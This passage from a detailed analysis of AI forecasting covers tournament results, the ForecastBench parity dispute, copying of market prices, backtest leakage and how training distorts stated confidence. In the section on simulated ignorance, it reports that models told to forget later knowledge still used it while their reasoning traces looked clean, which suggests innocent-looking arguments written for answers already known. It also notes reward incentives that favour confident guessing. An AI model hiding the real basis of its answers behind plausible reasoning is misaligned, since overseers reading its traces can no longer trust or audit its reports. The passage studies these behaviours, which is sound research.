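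The six scores don't form a clean trend, because the contest changed. Metaculus noted at the time that the Q4 2024 bot "team" was a single bot. Wilson and Bash report that the Q1 2025 contest added numeric and multiple-choice questions to the yes-or-no ones, and that the bots did badly on multiple choice. The Pros may have improved as they learned to work as a team. They also use AI tools in their research, so the "human" side is people with AI assistance.

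Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 the bot team beat the Pros by 3.47 points on 21 numeric questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. The bots trailed by 2.51 points on 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on nine multiple-choice ones. Metaculus warns against reading much into samples this small, but the near-tie depends partly on numeric questions, where forecasters do not estimate the probability of a single event.

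A customer is also more likely to use one bot than the median of ten. On its own, the top bot of the spring tournament scored −4.51 against the Pro team. In a ranking of individuals on the shared questions, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. Adding more bots helps only up to a point, because weak ones worsen the median. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Metaculus (2026) projected in February, based on single models that all use the same prompt, that AI systems could surpass the Pros by mid-2027.

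### The dispute over parity

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Software generates half of them from data series such as share prices and conflict statistics ("dataset questions"). The other half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets such as Metaculus and Polymarket ("market questions"). The two halves count equally in the overall score.

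In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems that were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The best, from the startup Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. Two submissions from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

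A p-value of 0.14 means that if the DeepMind system were as accurate as the superforecasters, there would be a 14% chance of it falling at least this far behind by luck alone. The result doesn't rule out equal accuracy, but it is hardly evidence for it. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that there is a lot of overlap between the confidence intervals, and it reads the results as a sign of parity rather than of an AI lead. It also notes that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

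The extrapolation is necessary because the two sides answered different questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the published data, reports that the 39 superforecasters forecast only once, on 21 July 2024. On the 57 market questions from that round that have since resolved, their Brier score was 0.0830 (lower is better), while the market price scored 0.1003. Their benchmark score is the difference, −0.0173. Cassi's system scored −0.0220 on later questions, measured against later prices. The comparison is fair only if markets were as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because AI systems now trade on them, the method understates what the newer systems achieved.

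Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters were a "frozen" target. They worked largely alone and with little updating, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts, and research has found that teams do better. The company also complains that some market questions are really data questions in disguise, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, NGOs and companies, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes clear. (Metaculus also lists its Pro Forecasters among its services.)

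Good Judgment's interest doesn't make its objection wrong, and the institute concedes the main point about the age of the baseline. But part of Good Judgment's case is now out of date too. It cited Metaculus's finding that the Pros led by a large margin every season, but in the spring results, published five or six weeks later, the gap was 1.25 points. In April it had dismissed an early AI lead on dataset questions as noise, after three of four DeepMind models fell back below the superforecasters. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the same preliminary board.

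The comparison also favours the humans in one respect. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that it sets a single language model against the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. This objection applies less to the leading systems now, since Cassi's system combines several models.

A new superforecaster round would answer the objection about the date. The institute announced one for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results from it yet. Good Judgment argues that the new results will also become outdated if the superforecasters again forecast only once.

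### The Metaculus Cup and betting profits

AI forecasters took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, according to Hindustan Times. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres and how much Brent crude would cost.

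The Cup is open to anyone, so its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. Its scoring also rewards being close to the right answer for as long as possible, which favours a program that can keep updating its forecasts. Participation counts for a lot too. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus' own simple bots ranked 33rd of 1,130 entrants, and all 32 who beat it were, like the bot, among the 54 who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third in that Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a Telling the Future article whose writer works with Preseen, nevertheless calls such placings "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

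Human participants share the $5,000 prize in proportion to their points, so they have less reason to exaggerate than they would with a winner-takes-all prize.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cites ForecastBench and the Cup for its claim that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. "Equal" fairly describes the ten-bot team in Metaculus's matched comparison, but that comparison doesn't support "beat", and most individual bots still trail most individual Pros.

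Some developers also bet on their systems' forecasts. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch gained 6% from June to September on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a prediction market, and that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. These were live bets against other people, but those who lost money with AI forecasters have little reason to announce it. Profits are also weak evidence of calibration. For example, if a system gives an event a 95% chance when the market price implies 60% and the true chance is 75%, betting on the event is profitable on average, even though the system's probability is 20 percentage points too high.

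### Borrowed confidence

Every market question on ForecastBench comes with the source market's price from ten days before forecasts are due, and a system may see that price in its prompt. To find out how much this helps, Dominus compared results from the organizers' own baseline models, which they run twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without it.

The benchmark reports results on a Brier Index, which Epoch AI describes as a scale from 0 to 100% where an uninformed guess gets 50%. The index equals 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. The table gives both figures for market questions in August 2026.

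| Forecasts on market questions | Brier Index | Adjusted Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.26 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Without the price, the baseline models scored barely better than someone who always says 50%. They scored far better when given the price, which improved the score in 29 of 30 runs. But a typical model would have scored even better by submitting the price unchanged as its forecast.

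However, 51.5 is a poor estimate of what a commercial system would score without market prices. ForecastBench's baseline models work without news, and a system that can search for news should do better. Nobody has run the same comparison for the outside entries.

After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus also found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market and none scored significantly better. Dominus describes this as losing to the price the systems "were handed", which is slightly unfair because the test uses the price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the one in the prompt and more accurate. Compared with the price in the prompt, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than if they had copied it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters each beat even the newer price on an uncorrected test (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that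 these two results don't need the correction because other people had singled out both entrants beforehand.

The Forecasting Research Institute had disclosed most of this itself. According to Dominus, the original ForecastBench paper reports that the top models all had access to the crowd's forecast and that the best model without it was less accurate. Good Judgment quotes the institute as saying that GPT-4.5 and other models "simply copy" market forecasts. GPT-4.5's probabilities correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

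Copying is the most plausible explanation for GPT-4.5, since it was given the market prices. For the outside entries, a close match with the price is much weaker evidence of copying. One anonymous system in the top 30 came within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. But half of all market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecaster will be close to the price on those. A system may also have found the same news that moved the market, or looked up a live price instead of using the one in its prompt. The developers don't publish their prompts, so we can't tell from the forecasts alone which of these happened. A much better test would be to change the price in the prompt and see whether the forecast changes with it.

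Superforecasters saw the prices too, and some used them. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Using the price is a reasonable way to forecast, since a good price contains information that one person may lack.

A system's record on questions that have a market can mislead customers who rely on it for questions that don't. If a system mostly repeats market prices, its calibration is the market's, and that calibration is lost when there is no price to repeat. For example, there may be no market price for how a company's sector might be regulated.

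Sometimes the borrowing is visible in the rationale. The Financial Times tested an AI system on the US central bank's interest rate decisions and found that it drew level with the market but did not beat it. In Good Judgment's summary of that test, the system's explanation for April 2026 stated that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A reader who believes this explanation knows not to count the forecast and the market price as two independent opinions. (The test used past decisions, with controls against leakage, so it is not live evidence.)

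### How far off the probabilities are

A ranking by accuracy does not show how far a system's probabilities ($p$) are from the observed frequencies ($f$), or in which direction. Metaculus provides an indirect measure of the distance. A standard correction to bots' forecasts from two tournaments improved their Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average. Such a correction can only remove the calibration part of the score, the average of $(p-f)^2$, so that part must have been about 0.016 or more. The square root of 0.016 is 0.126, so the probabilities were typically off by some 13 percentage points. Dai and colleagues found an uncorrected ECE of similar size for Claude Sonnet 4.

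Alur and colleagues corrected for hedging, whereas several bot makers in Metaculus's tournaments worried about overconfidence. One of them, whose bot finished eighth in Q2 2025, capped its forecasts at both ends to avoid large losses when it was occasionally overconfident. Among the prize winners of autumn 2025, those who capped their forecasts tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.48). The correlation comes from a survey, so the better developers may simply have been more likely to use caps.

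Both groups could be right, even about the same system. It might assign 85% to ordinary events that happen 95% of the time, and occasionally assign 99% to an event because it has misread something. Bot makers describe bots that mistake an open question for a resolved one and submit a near-certain forecast. Moving all its probabilities closer to 0% or 100% would improve the forecasts for ordinary events but make the rare blunders worse. A wrong 99% forecast scores almost the same as a wrong 95% forecast under the Brier score (0.98 against 0.90), but 161 points worse under the logarithmic score. Developers who compete on Metaculus therefore have more reason to fear overconfidence than developers who tune for the Brier score.

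Overconfidence appears to be much worse when a system lacks current information. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran a live test in which their full system had a Brier score of 0.1002 on 64 markets, too few to tell it apart from the market consensus. Metaculus notes that removing search made the score 3.6 times worse, which puts it near 0.36. A calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability $f$ has an expected score of $f(1-f)$, which never exceeds 0.25. Apart from luck, at least 0.11 of the 0.36 must therefore come from miscalibration, which corresponds to errors of about 33 percentage points. Without search, the models evidently gave confident forecasts of events they had little information about.

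Errors may also differ between "yes" and "no" forecasts. In Q2 2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the Metaculus tournament resolved "No". One bot maker found that his bot did well when it predicted "No" but lost points because of a bias towards "Yes". The prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes a reminder that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo". This advice suits a set of questions where four out of five proposed changes don't happen. On questions where change is more common, it could make the probabilities too low, so a good calibration record may not carry over.

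Another bot maker found that models generally gave forecasts in steps of 5% or 10%, even when asked for the nearest 1%. A system that does this cannot distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk, even if it is otherwise well calibrated.

Live tournaments have so far been too small to show how calibration varies by topic. The spring 2026 tournament had 297 questions in 17 categories, an average of about 17 per category, which is far too few to check calibration. Rankings may also differ between subjects. Foresight-32B, the specially trained model that Murphy could not statistically distinguish from base rates, reached first place in the sports section of Prophet Arena, another live benchmark.

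ForecastBench has enough data for a proper check, and outsiders can run it. The organizers begin to resolve a system's forecasts after 14 days and then release them for public download, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. Dominus worked with 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions, and some AI entries had answered as many as 3,076 of those questions. Excluding the half with prices near 0% or 100% would still leave such an entry with about 1,500. Comparing its errors when it stayed close to the market price with its errors when it didn't would also give some idea of how much of its calibration was its own rather than taken from the price.

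## Backtests: forecasts of events already past

Most published tests of AI forecasters are backtests, because live results take so long to arrive. The developer asks the system to forecast as if from a past date, withholds everything published since, and scores the answers immediately. The developer can also put the same questions to a new model, or to the old one with search switched off, to see what difference the change makes. Alur and colleagues used backtests to compare search methods, ways of combining runs, and statistical corrections. With live questions, they would have had to wait for new outcomes for each comparison.

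A backtest is valid only if the system doesn't know what happened. Leakage is information about the outcome that reaches the system anyway. It can come from the training data, search results or the choice of questions, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

### How the answer gets in

A language model learns from text written up to a cutoff date, so a fair backtest uses only later events. But developers publish cutoff dates as guidance and don't guarantee them. One version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and normally responded that it knew of no meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They don't treat this as proof that the model had learned from later text, because in October the press had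 already discussed a November visit, and the model may have guessed the day. A model's release date is a safer limit, but it fails too if the provider later adds news to the standing instructions that the model receives with every request.

Search engines can filter results by date, but they usually return the current version of a page. Alur and colleagues asked a search service about shares in the fashion company Tapestry, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024, and it returned the price from July 2025, taken from a live display on the page. Later events may also affect the ranking of results, even if every page is old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became famous only with the pandemic.

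Some models exploit such leaks more than others. When Alur and colleagues tried different language models in their system, OpenAI's OSS-120b had by far the best Brier score, 0.1076 against 0.1195 for the runner-up. They then found that 17% of its searches had returned leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions, and dismissed the result as illusory.

Leakage through the choice of questions is harder to notice. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a backtest in 2025 includes that question, the answer must already be known. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a system that knows the year can work out that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another could be answered in similar ways, without real forecasting.

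Other datasets consist of questions written after the events from news articles, which mostly report things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

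### How leakage hides overconfidence

Suppose a system gives a 90% probability to each of 100 events, and only 70 of them happen. In a backtest on the same events, a version with a later training cutoff has already learned about three quarters of the outcomes in training. It still gives 90% to the events it learned had happened, but it gives 2% to 22 of the 30 that didn't happen, because it learned those outcomes too.

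| | Forecasts of 90% | Share of these that happened | Forecasts of 2% | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 100 | 70% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Backtest with leakage | 78 | 90% | 22 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

In the backtest, the 90% forecasts look almost perfectly calibrated. But the system is no better at judging events it hasn't read about, so its next live 90% forecasts will again come true only about 70% of the time. Recalibrating on this backtest wouldn't help, because it would barely change the 90% forecasts.

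A system can benefit from even a vague memory of the outcome. If a hint moves a forecast a fraction $w$ of the way towards the outcome, the squared error is multiplied by $(1-w)^2$. A hint that moves the forecast halfway therefore removes 75% of the squared error, and one that moves it 30% of the way removes 51%, as Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*.

They also planted leaks by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but with the outcomes removed for one copy, the clean one. A single document per question that stated the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. Leakage inflates a system's measured accuracy most on the questions it would otherwise forecast worst. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.128 on the questions that were hardest for the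 clean copy and 0.010 on those that were easiest.

### Telling a model to forget

The newest models have the latest cutoffs, which leaves few past events for testing them. One workaround is to tell a model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Of these questions, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs and 276 after the latest. If the models had obeyed, they should have done about equally well on both sets.

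The instruction removed 48% of the models' advantage on the earlier questions. The reduction was 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

They also asked the models to reason in writing before answering and had GPT-4o check the reasoning traces for information from after the simulated date. In the table, the gap is the Brier score on the later questions minus the score on the earlier ones, so a larger gap means the model benefited more from information it was supposed to ignore.

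| Models | Gap when answering directly | Gap when reasoning first | Traces without later information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained for reasoning | 0.086 | 0.097 | 98.8% |
| Six others | 0.064 | 0.067 | 98.2% |

The models trained for reasoning had the largest gaps, and their traces passed the check very slightly more often than those of the other models. More importantly, almost all traces from both groups passed, yet the scores still showed an advantage. Someone who audited this backtest by reading the traces would have found almost nothing wrong.

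Li and colleagues suspect that reasoning training, which rewards both correct answers and text that follows instructions, teaches models to write innocent-looking arguments for answers they already know. Their experiment can't show this, because the two groups contain different models, and the reasoning models may have memorized more.

Individual traces also don't establish whether a model forecast an outcome or remembered it. A Gemini model, asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, cited a historical rate of around 10 to 20% and answered 4%. It may have remembered that there was no ceasefire, but 4% was also a sensible forecast for someone who didn't know.

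Zhang and Stadie caution that comparing scores before and after a cutoff can mislead, because models legitimately know more about the period around their cutoff, so their forecasts can get worse with time even without leakage. Comparing earlier and later questions made four of five leading models look contaminated, although every question had resolved after their cutoffs.

Li and colleagues checked whether the later questions were harder. Human forecasters scored about the same on both sets, 0.232 on the earlier and 0.243 on the later. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was in September, scored 0.204. DeepSeek's advantage may have come from background about those months rather than the outcomes themselves, but its forecasts weren't supposed to use either.

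The fixed date of January 2023 is a bigger problem. Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly could show some gap, because it would be forecasting at most 16 months ahead on the earlier questions and more than two years ahead on the later ones. The 52% may therefore overstate how badly the instruction fails, but it is still strong evidence against relying on such instructions in a backtest.

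### Two claims to match or beat humans

In 2024, Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety presented a forecasting system in *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. On 177 past Metaculus questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.0999, slightly worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. Recalibration improved the system's score to 0.0934, and the claim of superhuman performance rests on that figure. But Phan and colleagues did not recalibrate the crowd's forecasts, and the same gain of 0.0065 would have improved the crowd's score to 0.0887, better than the system's.

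The system also relied on date-restricted search. Its developers filtered out articles that obviously contained later information, but Paleka and colleagues note that such filters miss some of these articles. Danny Halawi, who had led earlier research on AI forecasters, reported informally that the result didn't hold up on a different set of questions. If nothing leaked, the test supports the claim that the system was about as accurate as the crowd on these 177 questions, but not the claim that it was "superhuman".

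The AIA Forecaster's result is better evidence. It scored 0.1076, slightly better than the superforecasters' median at 0.1110. It stayed ahead when Alur and colleagues recalibrated the superforecasters' forecasts, even at the setting that helped the superforecasters most. But even with 498 questions, the lead is small enough to be luck (p = 0.15). The 2024 system's lead over the crowd was about half as large, on roughly a third as many questions.

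The AIA Forecaster did worse against busy prediction markets. On 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology, its score was 0.1258, compared with 0.1106 for the market price. A weighted average of the two scored 0.106, with about a third of the weight on the AIA Forecaster, so the system did add some information. (The 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each used at five dates, which makes them weaker evidence than 1,610 separate events.)

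Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of their search results contained leaked information. Each forecast draws on many results, so the share of questions affected could be much higher. If ten agents read five results each and the leaks were spread evenly, more than half of the questions would be affected. In practice, leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower that share.

They used a language model to flag leaks, and removing everything it flagged worsened the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. In a harsher check, they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags, which gave 0.1166. Both changes are much smaller than the system's lead of 0.0034 over the superforecasters. However, people who reviewed 502 search traces by hand found 25 leaks, nine of which the model had missed. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain most of the system's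 skill, but the checks are weaker evidence that it doesn't explain the small lead over the superforecasters.

In the live test on 64 markets, the AIA Forecaster roughly matched the market price, which suggests that it has real skill when information about outcomes can't leak. But no superforecasters took part, so the claim that it is as accurate as they are rests on the backtest alone. The backtest is consistent with equal accuracy on ForecastBench's questions but doesn't show that the system is better.

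### Dated archives

Newer test environments try to control what a system can read. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes FABench, in which systems answer 287 questions as if it were 1 July 2026. They can search an archive of about 20 million news pages, all captured before that date, and old versions of 684 Wikipedia articles. The archive's search ranking uses only these documents. An earlier benchmark, BTF-2, ranks its stored pages with a live Google search, so later events could push pages to the top.

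FABench also offers live web search. A language model that sees neither the question nor the answer checks each page for later information, and it withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. Wang and colleagues had the same model review 3,087 pages again with more reasoning. It found later information in only 14 pages that had passed the first review, though it may have missed the same things both times.

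The archive provides a second check. All eight models that could search scored better with the screened web than with the archive alone, by an average of about 0.008 on the Brier score. Wang and colleagues infer that leakage can account for at most this difference. But if clean web pages are less useful than the archive, leakage could account for more. Even 0.008 is more than twice the AIA Forecaster's lead over the superforecasters.

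Remembering outcomes from training data doesn't seem to be a large problem here. Without search, the best model scored about 0.20, compared with 0.236 for always stating 62%, the share of questions that resolved "yes". A model that remembered many of the outcomes should have done much better than 0.20.

The choice of questions is harder to fix. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some questions were written with the outcomes visible. The set also includes only questions settled by mid-September, although some deadlines run as late as the end of the year. In their example, a market on whether GPT-6 would be released by 30 September could normally enter the set only if the release had already happened. Such questions tilt the set towards "yes". In an earlier set of 300 market questions from the same team, only 22% resolved "yes". A system that looks calibrated on one set could therefore give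 probabilities that are too high or too low on the other.

All 287 questions also start from the same date, so one major event can determine the answers to many of them. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a backtest that starts in September 2024 and covers American politics in 2025. A system that treats one candidate's victory as certain has about an even chance of appearing highly skilled on all the questions that depend on the election. The researchers recommend testing on several separate periods.

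FABench is also too small to measure calibration precisely. GPT-6 Astra had an ECE of 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.110, although their Brier scores were close. With 287 forecasts in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated system of similar accuracy could have an average ECE of up to about 0.06 by chance. Astra's result is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, while Opus 5.5's probably reflects some real miscalibration.

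Wang and colleagues don't compare FABench scores with live ones, so it is unknown whether the systems that do best on it also do best on future events, or if their calibration carries over. Some systems tested on past events, including the AIA Forecaster, have also done well live, but so have bots whose makers ran no backtests. A direct test would have unchanged systems forecast a set of questions live, then answer them again in the archive once the outcomes are known.

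Zhang and Stadie came close to this by comparing GPT-5.5's backtest forecasts with live forecasts from two related models. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger on questions that resolved shortly before its December 2025 cutoff than on those that resolved shortly after, which suggests leakage. Using a different comparison, they found no significant sign of leakage in four leading models, including GPT-5.5, but that test could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.05 to 0.11. The AIA Forecaster's lead over the superforecasters is less than a tenth of the smallest effect the test could reliably detect.

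## Experiments on training and prompting: what distorts and what corrects stated confidence

Tournaments and backtests can show that a system's probabilities are off, but not why. To find causes, researchers change how they train or prompt a model and measure how its stated confidence changes. Most of these experiments use exam-style questions, because a computer can mark the answers immediately. They therefore measure the model's confidence in its answer, and showing that the same causes distort its probabilities of future events requires further evidence.

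### From word probabilities to written percentages

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. For each word, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. This is a proper scoring rule, so if 70% of the texts that begin a certain way continue with "yes", the model does best by giving "yes" a probability of 70%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a model at this stage, called a base model, should have only a small calibration error.

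That argument covers the probabilities a model assigns to words. A written percentage is text, and the model learns to write "70%" where human authors tend to. This training never compares the number with how often such events happen. If pundits usually write "90%" about elections that their candidate wins half the time, a model that imitates them perfectly will write "90%" too.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured both kinds of probability in six models. They tested a base version of each model and an instruction-tuned version, which the developer had trained further to follow requests and hold conversations. On multiple-choice questions with four options, they read off the probability that the model's next word would be A, B, C or D. They also asked the model to write a percentage for each option separately.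 The table gives the average ECE across the six models.

| Version | Probability of the answer's letter | Written percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Instruction-tuned, in chat format | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Even the base models wrote badly calibrated percentages, but comparing the columns overstates the difference. The probabilities of the four letters can't add up to more than 100%, so they average at most 25%, which is also the share of options that are correct. Written percentages have no such limit, and a model that wrote 86% for every option would have an ECE of 0.61.

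In the fairer comparison, between the rows, the further training made both kinds of probability less well calibrated. It raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but also raised the ECE of the letter probabilities by 0.13, and the chat format added nearly 0.03 more to that error.

Reading off the probability of the word "Yes" works poorly as an alternative to written percentages if the model reasons first. Once the model has written an argument for "Yes", that word is almost certain to follow. When Dai and colleagues tried this method on forecasting questions with Llama 3.3 70B, the ECE was 0.265, compared with 0.119 for written percentages.

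### Rewards for sounding sure and for guessing

Developers usually train a base model further on human preferences. People choose between pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a finding by Leng and colleagues (2025) that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. If so, the same answer scores higher with "I'm 95% sure" than with "I'm 70% sure", and training pushes the language model towards the higher number.

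Training for mathematics and other problems with checkable answers gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Over 100 questions, a model with a 30% chance of guessing each one correctly earns about 30 points if it guesses and none if it answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks are scored this way too, so developers who want a high ranking have a reason to build models that guess. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

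A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive to guess. If a mistake loses one point, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so it is better not to answer. If a mistake loses three points, guessing is better only when the chance of being right is above 75%, since 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few tests for made-up answers would leave the incentive to guess in place on the existing benchmarks.

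*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead tested partial credit for answering "I don't know". With a credit of 0.3, for example, a model gains from guessing only if its chance of being right is above 30%. Moderate credit considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

An AI forecaster usually can't abstain, because it has to give a number. Training that rewards only right answers also affects that number, because the reward doesn't depend on it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Right-or-wrong training raised accuracy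 from 39.7% to 63.0%. Afterwards, the model's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level for separating right answers from wrong ones.

Those are the figures that a model would get by writing 100% after every answer, since 100% − 63% = 37%. On six other question sets, accuracy was 53.9% and the ECE 0.46, which again is the whole distance to 100%. The base model had an ECE of 0.40 on those sets with nearly the same accuracy, so training had made its confidence worse. (On HotpotQA itself, the ECE fell from 0.53, but only because the model now got more answers right.)

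*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues from theory that training a model with right-or-wrong rewards inherently makes it overconfident. The paper's experiment is consistent with this, but it involved only one small model.

### Own answers, hearsay and answer formats

The prompt can also change a model's stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In one version, the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and in the other as part of the user's message. On average, models rated the answer 18 percentage points more likely to be correct when it appeared as their own. The difference was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B.

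One suggested correction is to present a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of written percentages by 0.18 on average. However, the models were asked about all four options for every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and lowering confidence in every answer would have reduced the ECE. The result therefore doesn't show that the models got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

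If the bias extends to forecasting, it could affect systems that rate their own work, such as the AIA Forecaster's supervisor. But the supervisor improved the score in tests by Alur and colleagues, so any bias didn't outweigh its benefit.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether the wording of new evidence affects the probabilities that models give. It used 240 descriptions of everyday situations, each with a conclusion, a sentence that supports it and a sentence that undermines it. For instance, wet ground and people carrying umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should make rain less likely. Models gave a probability for the conclusion before and after reading a supporting or undermining sentence, which began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

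In all 15 setups, which included models as recent as Claude Sonnet 5.5, the probability moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of them, it moved 2 to 9 points further when the fact was presented as something the model had "learned" than as something "someone said". Discounting hearsay is sensible, and Jhang doesn't claim to know the right discount. But a discount can only justify a smaller move, and in several setups the "someone said" wording also made the probability move in the wrong direction more often.

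AI forecasters read mostly news, much of which reports what people said. A summary that turns "the minister said the talks had succeeded" into "the talks succeeded" could shift a forecast by several points without any new evidence.

The answer format can make the same model look more or less cautious. Jhang also had models give either one probability or five with weights, and averaged the five. Asking for five reduced the share of answers at the very ends of the scale in every setup, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. In some setups, it also made the probability respond less to new evidence, by up to 14 points.

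### Do AI forecasters exaggerate or hedge?

Most of these causes should make models overconfident, and Dai and colleagues found overconfidence in forecasts on Metaculus and Polymarket questions. Alur and colleagues claim instead that language models hedge towards 50%, so that an event with a true probability of 85% may get a forecast of 60%. They suspect that this hedging comes from preference training, which Leng and colleagues connect with overconfidence. Both groups could be right if people prefer firm answers about facts and cautious ones about the future, but neither finding shows that people do.

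One of the two examples that Alur and colleagues give is weak evidence of hedging. The question was whether an index of American corporate bonds would rise over a month. The model estimated from past months that this happens about 61% of the time, considered interest rates and the coming election, and answered 60%. The index rose, but a calibrated forecaster with the same information could also have answered 60%.

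Their better evidence is that pushing forecasts away from 50% improved the Brier score. But the forecasts they pushed were averages of ten runs, and an average can be too close to 50% even if no single run is. Suppose two analysts both start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Somebody with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or about 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%.

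The superforecasters' median shows the same pattern. Alur and colleagues found that it scored best when they stretched it with a slope of 1.72 (the formula follows below), almost exactly the 1.73 that they use for their own system. That setting comes from work by Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) on combining experts' forecasts. If a median of skilled humans needs as much stretching as an average of AI runs, the need for it isn't good evidence of a habit peculiar to language models. (The best slope for the AI system on those questions was higher, 2.27, so some extra hedging may remain.)

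Averaging can't be the whole explanation, however. When Dai and colleagues averaged ten forecasts from Llama 3.3 70B, the ECE fell only from 0.119 to 0.099. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.164 to 0.148. Repeated answers from one model with the same information add little to each other, whereas the AIA Forecaster's agents search separately and may find different articles.

| | Dai and colleagues | Alur and colleagues |
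|---|---|---|
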